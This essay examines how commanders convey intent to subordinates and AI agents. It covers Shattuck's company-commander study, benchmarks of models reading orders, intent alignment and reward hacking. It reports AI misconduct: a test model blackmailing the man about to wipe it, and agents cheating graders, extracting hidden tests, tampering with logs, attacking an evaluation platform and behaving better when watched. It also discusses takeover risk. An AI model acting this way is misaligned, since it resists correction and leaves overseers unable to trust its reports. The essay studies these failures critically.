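Commanders do not always make their intent easy to infer. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 written statements of intent, ranging from 21 to 484 words. One American brigade commander, preparing for an exercise in California, wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he replied with some irritation that if the battalion failed, another task force would not get through. The battalion commander learned more about the purpose from this reply than from the written statement.

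Organisations other than armies also rely on subordinates to understand a purpose. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) describe the same arrangement in air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where remote supervisors supply procedures and the people on site adapt them.

Few researchers have measured how well this works. Lawrence Shattuck, then a lieutenant colonel in the U.S. Army, ran an experiment with four active-duty battalions: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Shattuck explains in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* that each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Each battalion's four company commanders then had a week to write their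 own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They believed the exercise was practice in writing orders.

Shattuck then sent each of the sixteen company commanders two situation reports. In the first, something blocked the company from completing its task, though it could still help achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the second, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to deal with both. Each battalion commander said what the company commanders ought to do, then judged what they had decided.

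The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions (53 per cent) matched their intent. In three of these, the company commander had misread the information and matched the intent only by coincidence. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had named, but he or she accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 decisions (34 per cent) matched.

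The stricter count is probably too strict. Mission command invites subordinates to choose a different method for the same purpose, and some of the decisions along the right lines may have done that. Removing only the three coincidences leaves 14 matches, or 44 per cent. The sample was also small. Even if we treat the 32 decisions as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 53 per cent figure runs from about 36 to 69 per cent. The study still makes it hard to believe that trained officers reliably know what their commander would want once the plan has failed.

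Officers whose decisions matched began by establishing where friendly and enemy forces were. They cited the battalion's procedures and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The others generally did not mention the intent. Some made tactical mistakes, such as moving a company when the enemy would have caught it on the move, and a few refused to decide without more information. Others kept to their assigned task even when an event in a neighbouring area threatened the purpose of the whole operation. In some cases the two commanders defined a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently.

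The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that longer service helped. This is a little surprising, given how much doctrine relies on shared experience, though a study of sixteen officers could easily miss a moderate effect. The finding is mildly encouraging for agents, because the successful officers mostly read the order carefully and checked the situation against it.

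### Machines that read orders

In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, the Dutch researchers Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) built a tool for commanders who want software to compare possible plans in a simulated battle. The software needs a way to score each plan, and previously somebody had to program the commander's intent into it by hand. With the new tool, commanders write their intent in their own words, and the tool analyses the vocabulary and grammar to extract the relevant information. It then shows its interpretation to the commander, who can correct it, and converts the result into a measure of how well a plan achieves the intent.

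Schadd and colleagues proposed a numerical metric for how well such a tool understands an intent, which they describe as a first step, but their test with users was qualitative. Platoon commanders from the 11th Airmobile Brigade were "positively surprised" by how much the tool understood, and liked being able to check its interpretation. Their surprise depends partly on how little they had expected. They were also judging how well the tool understood an intent as written, before anything had gone wrong, whereas Shattuck's officers had to apply an intent to a situation their commander had not foreseen.

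*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2022) directly compares people and machines using the board game Risk. The researchers asked players to place their troops, rate how far they were pursuing each of six goals, list up to eight constraints on their strategy, and then describe the strategy in ordinary English. Other people, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and a small language model that the researchers had trained on about a thousand examples then tried to recover the goals and constraints from the descriptions.

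| Reader | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |
| Small trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |

The readers were paid volunteers who had completed only a short tutorial, so little can be inferred from their scores about how officers would perform. Players may also have used the rating scales differently, in which case nobody could have recovered their exact answers from the text. Because the players filled in the form before writing their descriptions, they may have reused its wording. Still, the small model beat a much larger one, which shows that a modest amount of training on one kind of commander can matter more than general ability.

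Some designers now take this ability for granted. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes that a language model should extract the higher commander's intent from the written order, along with the implied tasks, which a unit must do even though the order doesn't list them. For example, an order to seize an objective may imply securing the road that leads to it. But the paper defines implied tasks as those a commander identifies by his or her own judgement, so a model can't extract them just by finding the right line of text.

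*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tests this directly. It gave twenty language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them contradictory. The models had to write a mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its task really is before anyone proposes a plan. Military planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another language model graded the answers against them. The best system, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements.

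The models satisfied 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgement that no document stated. They scored 66 per cent, one of their better results, on the part of the analysis covering the higher headquarters' mission and intent. They did worst, at 31 per cent, on identifying the information the commander would need for later decisions.

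In one of the crises, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians while planners have separate instructions to prepare for possible regime change. A competent staff would see that the two must stay visibly apart, or the protective mission will look like the start of an invasion. Claude Opus 5's analysis listed the regime's weaknesses in one place and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another. But although it had the facts, it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the commander's whole approach.

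About 60 per cent of the failures were plain omissions like this. Some may reflect the 3,000-word limit, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both scored higher without it. A model may also work something out but not write it down. Giving models more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human staff write analyses for comparison, so nobody knows what a good planning team would score. Four planners who graded a sample of the models' answers agreed only moderately, and they split two against two on 26 of 190 verdicts. The scores also cannot be compared with Shattuck's 53 per cent, because his officers had to choose an action and the models had to write a thorough document. For a fair comparison, an agent would receive the same battalion order and situation reports as the company commanders, and the battalion commander would judge all the answers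 without knowing who wrote them.

Any such test needs an authoritative record of what the commander meant. Shattuck got one by asking the commander. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which presents a system for steering spacecraft with spoken-style commands, describes writing the intended mission first and then generating the command from a template, so that the right answer is known exactly. However, commands made from templates are much tidier than the ones people give. The system's language model must also leave blank whatever the command does not specify. That is sensible for docking a spacecraft, where later planning stages fill in the rest, but it leaves the hardest part of understanding an order, working out what was left unsaid, to those stages.

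Understanding an order can also require reading it against other orders. A commander normally means an order to be carried out within the standing rules, and does not repeat those rules each time. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) reports tests in which some small language models responded to a request concerning a base's east gate by sending several agents there, which left other gates unwatched and broke a standing policy. Gemma-2B made no such mistakes on any of the ten test commands.

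### The argument from ambiguity and context

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (2026), written for the Australian Army's research centre, the philosopher Jamie Freestone thinks that these difficulties lie in language itself and that better models will not remove them. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural language is ambiguous, and hearers rely on context to resolve the ambiguity.
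2. Much of that context is not in the message. The receiver must know it already or find it in the surroundings.
3. Human subordinates get it from shared culture, schooling and training, and even they sometimes misread orders disastrously.
4. AI agents lack much of this context. They also have to turn an order into something exact, such as computer code, so a misreading passes straight into action.
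5. In high-stakes tasks, it would not be good enough for machines to be as reliable as people are with one another.
6. Armies should therefore not command agents in natural language where the stakes are high.

Freestone supports the first premise with an account of how language evolved. Human speakers were partly allies and partly rivals, so they had no reason to make their language fully explicit. Programming languages, by contrast, have designers who want the machine to cooperate completely, so each expression has one meaning and the programmer has to supply everything the machine needs. Asked to book a flight for "next Wednesday, some time around 7", an agent has to guess which Wednesday the traveller means and how close to seven is close enough. (Freestone has a separate worry about hostile text that poses as an order.)

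The first two premises are true. To illustrate the second, Freestone quotes Schadd and colleagues on implicit intents, which commanders hold without stating, such as the wish to avoid casualties. But the receiver may already have the information that the message leaves out. One of Freestone's own examples, borrowed from the psychologist Steven Pinker, is that Ralph is an elephant and elephants have tusks. People know without being told that Ralph doesn't share his tusks with the herd. Language models have this background knowledge too, because they were trained on a great deal of text by people who took such things for granted. Their knowledge also includes the published doctrine, which *MA-Bench* was designed for them to use.

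The fourth premise is therefore too sweeping. Freestone's evidence for the claim that agents cannot resolve ambiguity comes mainly from work from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. They still have some trouble with wording. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) found that the answers of five LLaMA and Gemma models varied when only the phrasing of a request changed. Agents most plainly lack local knowledge, such as what a particular commander means by "delay" or which unit lost its bridging equipment last week. Published texts don't contain this knowledge. An army can supply some of it in documents, and Freestone agrees that training a model on an army's own material would help.

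The results from *MA-Bench* suggest that the problem may lie in the models rather than in English. The models tested were given the local context in documents written for the purpose, but still missed two-thirds of the conclusions they had to infer. This weakness is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to command agents by intent in the near future. Freestone writes that "the models will improve, the medium (NL [natural language]) will not". But armies train officers because how well an order works depends on the receiver as well as the medium.

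Ambiguity affects people too, which also counts against the argument. In Shattuck's study, roughly half of the decisions failed to match the commander's intent. If this made natural language unfit for command, armies would have to stop using it with human officers as well. Freestone's fifth premise is meant to block this reply by holding machines to a higher standard. The reasons offered for that standard are that people can feel guilt, lose face and be court-martialled, while agents cannot. Those may be good reasons, but they have little to do with language and would apply equally to an agent that never misread an order.

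A better reason for the higher standard, which Freestone does not give, is that an army running the same model in every company could misread an order the same way everywhere at once. A human captain who misreads an order misdirects one company, and the captain in the next valley may well read it correctly.

A more exact language would not solve the commander's problem either, because a precise order can still fail to cover what the commander did not foresee. Armies have worked for years on battle management languages, which state orders in a form that has only one interpretation. Such a language could express "seize the bridge intact" precisely, and the company would still arrive to find the mines.

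Freestone's practical advice holds up better than the general conclusion. It includes making agents brief back, or restate the order in their own words before acting, as Schadd and colleagues' tool does. This would catch the wrong Wednesday. But Shattuck's company commanders had all briefed their plans back to the battalion commander, and many still went wrong once the plan no longer fitted the situation. Since a restatement only confirms that both sides agree about the plan, a commander who wants to know whether they agree about the purpose would do better to ask the agent what it will do if the bridge turns out to be mined.

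### Whether correct inference is enough

Suppose that an agent answers such questions well. Someone may still doubt that it understands the commander, and the doubt can mean several things.

An agent that responds differently when an order is reworded may be reacting to the wording and not to the purpose. Because of this concern, Kunievsky and Evans define a model as understanding what users intend if it gives the same distribution of responses whenever the intent is the same, however users phrase it, and a different distribution when the intent differs. They measure this by dividing the variation in a model's responses into shares due to changes of purpose, changes of wording, and chance.

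For example, one could apply the measure by repeatedly giving an agent two purposes, each worded two ways, and counting how often it recommends the ford.

| Purpose | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the brigade across | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Keep the enemy from crossing | 20% | 0% | 10% |

Purpose accounts for 49.5 per cent of the variation here, wording for 4 per cent and chance for the other 46.5. Kunievsky and Evans tested models on topics such as health, travel and logistics. Purpose typically accounted for a larger share of the variation in larger models, though the gains were uneven and often small.

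This is a useful measure, but it does not check whether the responses are right. An agent that reliably recommended the ford for the wrong purpose, and never for the right one, could get the same score as an agent that did the reverse. Kunievsky and Evans accept this because they set out to measure consistency, not accuracy, but a commander needs both. Their definition also identifies an intent with the responses the user wants, so two requests that call for the same responses count as having the same intent. But a brigade might want the ford either to attack or to withdraw. The right advice tonight would be the same in both cases, but the company would need to know the purpose by morning.

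A second doubt is that the agent may be right by luck, like the three company commanders whose misreadings led them to the matching decision. Shattuck could identify them because he knew their reasons as well as their answers. More cases would probably have exposed them too, since a misreading that works at one bridge is unlikely to work at the next five. This suggests that understanding a purpose largely means getting it right across many different situations, including ones where the obvious reading of the words leads to the wrong decision.

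Philosophers often give a similar account of what it is to understand *why* something is true. Alison Hills, for instance, lists the abilities to follow an explanation, to give one in your own words, and to draw the right conclusion when the reasons change. An examiner can test an agent for each of these abilities. Searle's objection would apply even to an agent that passed every test, but it does not predict any difference in behaviour.

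The more practical difficulty is choosing the cases. An agent that succeeds on hard tasks may still fail on easy ones, so it has to be tested on far more cases than a captain would. It can answer hundreds overnight, but the commander has to decide the right answer to each, and may find, as some of the battalion commanders perhaps did, that the statement of intent was less clear than it had seemed.

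## Pursuing the purpose rather than the measure of it

An agent that could answer every question about the commander's purpose might still work toward something else. Swindlers usually understand very well what their victims want. A commander therefore has to know both whether the agent understands the purpose and whether it is trying to achieve it.

### Trying to do what the commander wants

Researchers in AI safety call this property intent alignment. The usual definition comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do, and he explained the term similarly on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns only motive, so an assistant who misreads an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect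 is still aligned. In this sense, all of Shattuck's company commanders may have been aligned with their battalion commanders, though nearly half of their decisions missed the intent.

Christiano adds that he means the definition *de dicto* rather than *de re*. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, which is about the particular thing wanted, the assistant is not trying to do what the operator wants, because that would mean buying oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, it is trying to do whatever the operator wants and is mistaken about what that is.

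The difference matters to a commander when plans change. If the brigade commander decides to stay on the near bank, a captain who has made the river crossing itself the goal may keep working for it, while one whose goal is whatever the commander wants will drop it on hearing the news.

One of Anthropic's test scenarios shows how badly the first kind of commitment can turn out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reprints the reasoning of a model assigned to serve American interests in an invented company. The company had changed direction and was about to wipe the model. The model reasoned that it could not serve American interests once it was gone, so it decided to blackmail the man in charge of the wipe over an affair. It was defending a goal against the people entitled to change it. After further training, a model in the same position reasoned that the new leaders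 had different priorities and that this was their right.

Doing what someone wants you to do is also different from pursuing everything they want. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who wants their parents to be well looked after but does not want an employee to do it. Similarly, the brigade commander may want the town beyond the river taken without wanting this company to take it. Christiano's definition covers only what the operator wants the system to do. Command by intent requires somewhat more, because the subordinate has to work from the wider purpose when the orders no longer cover the situation.

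Neither kind of commitment should allow an agent to succeed by changing the commander's mind. An agent that only wanted the commander to end up satisfied could tell the commander that the crossing was hopeless and then organise an orderly withdrawal. Christiano concedes that "what the operator wants" is even harder to make precise than "trying".

### What sharing a purpose involves

Bratman's account of individual intention centres on plans. In a 1992 paper, he also gave three conditions for acting together in what he called shared cooperative activity. Two people singing a duet are mutually responsive if each adjusts to what the other does and intends, knowing that the other is doing the same. They are committed to the joint activity if each intends that they sing the duet together, and to mutual support if each is ready to help when the other falters. Bratman imagined two singers who coordinate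 perfectly, although each would be delighted to see the other miss a note. They lack only the third condition, and the audience will not notice unless one of them makes a mistake.

An agent with a working data link can change its plan when the brigade runs late, and the brigade can change its plan when the agent reports mines. But enemies in a firefight also respond closely to each other, so this responsiveness is weak evidence of whose purpose the agent is serving.

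To be committed to the joint activity, the agent would have to aim to get the brigade across. It would then prefer a successful crossing by another company's route to a failed one at the ford it had found. Bratman allowed partners to have different reasons for taking part. One person may help paint a house to change its colour, and another to get rid of the mildew. A soldier may fight for the pay. By the same reasoning, an agent may help because training rewarded helping, as long as that reason keeps it working for the crossing. This becomes a problem if a convincing report brings the same reward as a crossing.

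Mutual support is the hardest condition to check. Suppose the commander sends the grid reference of the wrong ford. A supportive agent points out the mistake, even though this delays its own task and nobody would have blamed it for going where it was sent. An examiner could plant mistakes like this in exercises and count how often the agent reports them.

The support is also supposed to be mutual. A commander owes soldiers rescue and backing, but it is unclear what, if anything, a commander owes software. Bratman set aside activities within institutions that have structures of authority, so even a captain and a brigade commander fit his account only loosely. A commander can probably manage without full cooperation in Bratman's sense, but still needs the agent to be committed to the joint activity, and the usual way of training agents puts that commitment at risk.

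### How a score can take the purpose's place

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and receives a score for each. An agent trained this way can understand the purpose of its work and still pursue a high score instead.

1. Developers cannot directly measure whether an agent served a purpose, so they measure something close to it, such as whether its code passes a set of tests or whether a grader approves its report.
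2. Training makes whatever the agent did in its high-scoring attempts more likely in future.
3. In some of those attempts, the agent scored well by exploiting a gap between the measure and the purpose.
4. The score is the same either way, so training strengthens the exploit along with the honest work.
5. An agent that understands what the grader is looking for is better at both. Training can therefore improve its grasp of the purpose while teaching it to pursue something else.

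The name for the result is reward hacking: scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

Suppose an agent trains on simulated river crossings, and a grader awards a point for a report with photographs of a usable ford. Honest scouting earns the point in 40 per cent of attempts, because often there is no ford within reach. Photographing any shallow stretch from a flattering angle earns it in 90 per cent. At first the agent fakes one report in a hundred. If each round of training makes each method more common in proportion to how often it earned the point, the odds of faking grow by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 per round. The agent fakes 57 per cent of its reports after six rounds and 97 per cent after ten.

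Real training is messier than this, but the example shows that the agent can start with hardly any tendency to deceive. It also shows why penalties may not stop faking. If inspectors catch half the fakes and award them nothing, faking still earns the point 45 per cent of the time, so it keeps spreading, but more slowly. The inspectors would have to catch more than five fakes in nine to reverse the trend. If they never catch one particular style of fake, that style will become more common relative to all the others.

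None of this proves that the agent *wants* a high score. Christiano warned in 2018 against inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution selected human beings for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to have as many children as possible. An agent might instead have learned particular shortcuts, or a real interest in the task that gives way when the task gets hard. These differences would affect what the agent did at a real bridge, where there is no grader. An agent that had learned shortcuts would use the ones it knew, while one that wanted a high score would look for whatever now served as the score, probably the commander's opinion of it.

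### Agents that cheat knowingly

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, catalogued reward hacking in its own evaluations by monitoring the models' written reasoning. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes the behaviour to misalignment, on the grounds that the models knew cheating went against what users intended and did it anyway.

This finding goes further than showing that agents can pass tests without satisfying people. In another METR trial, an agent working on real software projects often wrote code that passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. That agent may have been doing its best. It is harder to say this of an agent that recognises the user would object and carries on anyway, at least if its written reasoning is a fair guide to why it acted.

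Misunderstanding is also unlikely to explain why some models of that time gamed their tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in scenarios that included a game of chess and a threatened shutdown. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scenarios by far the most, often even when its instructions forbade it.

METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of its prompts can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, so the post is unlikely to make the model look worse than it was.

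The best-known case came in July. Agents taking a computer-security test tampered with logs and attacked the platform Hugging Face to get a good mark, according to Christiano's description, as reported in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

The newest models do better on at least one test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan's benchmark, which gives agents chances to cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1 per cent. But Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A commander's choice of supplier could therefore matter more than any instruction in the order.

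Even the low rates add up over a long mission. If an agent meets fifty opportunities to cheat and treats each independently, a rate of 0.8 per cent gives a 33 per cent chance that it will cheat at least once, and a rate of 4.1 per cent gives an 88 per cent chance.

The low rates may also make the models look better than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a test environment in which Fable 5.2 had cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. In a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 seemed almost perfectly honest until a closer look showed that it had claimed to use numbers that differed materially from those in its code. It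 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across that set, although Gray Swan's benchmark found no clear difference between the two. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a model that behaves better when it knows its behaviour is being measured will look better in an acceptance trial than in the field.

### Whether training in values carries over

If scores are an unreliable way to teach a purpose, developers can try to teach the values behind it. They cannot train an agent on every situation, so this works only if the values carry over to situations unlike those in training.

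Kutasov and colleagues tested this with scenarios in which an agent could serve its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it did these things.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
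| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A set nearly three times as large, with the same kind of reasoning | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct helped surprisingly little on their own, but they helped a great deal when the reasons for the conduct were added. The most interesting result is in the last row, where the training conversations showed a person facing the dilemma and the AI only giving advice. That training set was one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one, yet it produced the best overall results on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training directly on scenarios like the test lowered the test figure but brought no matching improvement elsewhere. Armies state the purpose of an order for much the same reason that explaining good conduct helped here.

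Documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why, also helped. Together with stories about admirable AIs, they cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. But the models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believed and what "you" believed, which suggested that they had not fully taken on the character described. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

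Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, is more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* states that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also lists recent misconduct outside invented scenarios, including cyber exploits aimed at real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

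The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues showed that well-chosen training can carry over, though most of their first attempts did not. They measured this mainly on two older models and three kinds of temptation, whereas Lindsey describes what tends to happen across a company's models, which also receive many other kinds of training.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits survived later reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that later training were designed to make the model harmless. They did not test whether the values would survive long training on tasks that reward cheating, and they say they do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in that setting. Those are the conditions in the river-crossing example, so a commander cannot yet assume that an agent's good principles will govern how it reports on a ford.

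### How far the problem could go

Christiano now thinks that failures like these could end in disaster. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures that he gave in Toronto in November. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them.

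His argument starts from reward hacking. Training produces models that pursue high scores, and they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim at complete control.

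Christiano would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the chance is much lower because they will not build it that way. According to Infobae, in September he estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15 per cent chance within three. He describes all such numbers as subjective opinion.

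The argument depends most on the two steps that the agents at Hugging Face did not take. A student who steals an exam paper wants a good mark on one test, which is a limited aim. Such students rarely try to take over the university, but they would also have little chance of succeeding. An agent that cared about scores in general would have a reason to try to control whoever awarded them, if it found that this could secure its score. The cheating that researchers have recorded fits this motive, but it fits a collection of bad habits nearly as well.

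Some researchers at Anthropic are more hopeful. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues expect their methods to keep working as they scale them up, but regard the alignment of superintelligent systems as unsolved. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved benchmark results for all ten kinds of failure it tackled, including privacy violations, without making the models less capable. If AI systems can do this work, repairs might keep pace with new failures.

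That is good evidence about failures we already know how to measure. It is weaker evidence about the agent at the ford, because a benchmark for honesty is itself a score. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on their test, its scores improved more than the model did.

### Officers who satisfy the report

Human subordinates also learn to pursue the measure rather than the purpose. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the U.S. Army War College described how officers routinely certified things that had not happened, largely because they had more requirements than time to meet them. A 2002 study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Headquarters still expected and received reports of full compliance.

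Most of the officers at first denied lying and spoke of checking the box or giving headquarters what it wanted. Wong and Gerras called this ethical fading, in which people stop seeing that a choice has a moral side. The models METR tested differed in one respect, since their reasoning showed awareness that they were going against the user's intentions.

AI agents, like people, seem more likely to cheat when a target is too hard to meet. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task and raised the target beyond what the model could easily reach, the model exploited flaws in the grading.

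The officers often had a defence that the agents lack. A captain who falsely reported that the company had completed an online course might have spent the day on gunnery instead, believing that this better served the Army's real purpose. An agent that fakes a photograph of a ford defeats the purpose of its task to satisfy the reporting requirement. The captain's superiors had also filed false reports themselves and knew roughly how much to believe, whereas a commander reading an agent's report has no comparable experience. The defence is only partial, because Wong and Gerras found false reporting during operations as well as in barracks, and people who get used to signing untrue statements about unimportant matters may also sign them about important ones.

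Wong and Gerras wanted the Army to impose fewer requirements and its leaders to accept honest reports of less than full compliance. Developers could do something similar. In the river-crossing example, if the grader also gave a point for a truthful report that there was no ford, honest scouting would earn the point almost every time and faking would disappear. But the agent could then learn to report that there was no ford without looking. Armies have the same problem with captains, but they can tolerate it partly because most captains want the brigade to get across.

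## Acting on goals nobody stated

An agent can be entirely willing to serve the commander without knowing most of what the commander wants, because nobody has told it. No captain would take an order to seize a bridge as permission to waste the company's own soldiers, even though the order doesn't mention sparing them.

### Why no order is complete

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered what they called the frame problem while trying to describe actions in formal logic. A logical rule can state what an action changes. For example, if a truck drives to the river, it is then at the river. But a program cannot conclude from this rule that the truck is still green or that the river is as deep as before. Somebody would have to add a rule for each of the endless things that an action does not change. Logicians have since found workable ways to state that things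 stay as they are unless a rule specifies a change.

Philosophers borrowed the name for the wider problem of how anyone picks out the few facts that matter without first going through all the ones that don't. Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving irrelevant facts, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

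Language models do far better than Dennett's robots, though they can still miss an obvious fact. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that four chat assistants were asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four advised walking, although the car has to be there. People don't think to mention that in the question. A commander writing an order has the same difficulty, because what the order needs to state depends on what its reader will overlook and on what happens as it is carried out.

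Economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Both parties understand, without writing it down, that the seller need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. People leave such terms out because they cannot foresee every case, drafting takes effort, and some conditions would be impossible to verify later. They may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to know more by the time it matters. The paper argues that developers misspecify the goals of AI systems for much the same reasons, so these errors are routine and largely unavoidable. Mission command relies on deliberate gaps. The brigade commander leaves the method open because the captain will know more on arrival.

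When people leave things out of their instructions or agreements, law and custom fill the gaps. Courts read unwritten terms into contracts, and traders know the habits of their trade. Soldiers have the law of war, doctrine and the customs of their unit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to draw on law and custom in the same way. Local custom is the hard part for language models. *NormGym* (2026) tested agents in communities with unfamiliar norms and found that the agents learned only from their own violations, not from watching others keep or break the rules. Training barely improved this. A sergeant would have to correct a recruit who learned this way separately for every mistake. *Reading the Room* (2026) suggests that agents may pick up patterns that resemble what they would write anyway, rather than the behaviour that the group enforces, which could explain the result.

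### What commanders leave unsaid

Avoiding casualties is only one of the intents a commander has but doesn't state. At the bridge, the commander leaves at least four kinds of intent unstated, and the agent would have to look for each in a different place.

| What goes unstated | Example at the bridge | Where the agent might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing limits, such as avoiding needless casualties | A family is sheltering in the toll house, so the company should not shell it if there is another way across | The law of war, rules of engagement, doctrine |
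| The purpose of the next command up | The division wants tanks on the far bank by dawn, but the ford can carry only infantry | The division's order, if the agent has it |
| The commander's personal preferences | This commander wants bad news at once, even with half the facts missing | Past orders and reactions |
| Interests of which the commander is unaware | Shelling has damaged a chemical works upstream, and the water at the ford is poisonous | The river |

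A well-written order includes much of the higher command's purpose. The commander has no view about the water at the poisoned ford, so this is not strictly a case of implicit intent, but the commander would form a view immediately on hearing of the poison.

### How far beyond the words to go

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow. At the bridge, they take the agent further and further from what the commander said:

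1. **Instructions:** what the commander told it to do. The agent attacks the bridge.
2. **Expressed intentions:** what the commander meant. The agent looks for another way across.
3. **Revealed preferences:** what the commander's behaviour suggests they prefer.
4. **Informed preferences:** what the commander would want if rational and informed. The agent avoids the poisoned ford.
5. **Interests:** what is objectively good for the commander.
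6. **Values:** what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

Gabriel finds fault with all of the first five. Instructions can be obeyed too literally, as King Midas's wish for a golden touch was. Intentions can be mistaken or wicked, and they don't cover situations that nobody foresaw. Behaviour reveals people's addictions and prejudices along with their wishes, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. A rational, well-informed person can still want to do harm. Stealing may be in my interest even though I have no right to steal. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that let a person direct the AI within limits. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to put into practice. That criticism is fair in general,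 but it matters less to armies, which have already written down many of their limits.

Gabriel mainly considers one person with one assistant. An agent serving a brigade commander should give very little weight to the commander's personal interests. It ought to report a failed crossing truthfully, even though the failure might end the commander's career. It should consider instead what the commander is trying to achieve in that post. With this change, armies ask roughly the same of a captain, who is to follow the commander's expressed intentions within legal limits.

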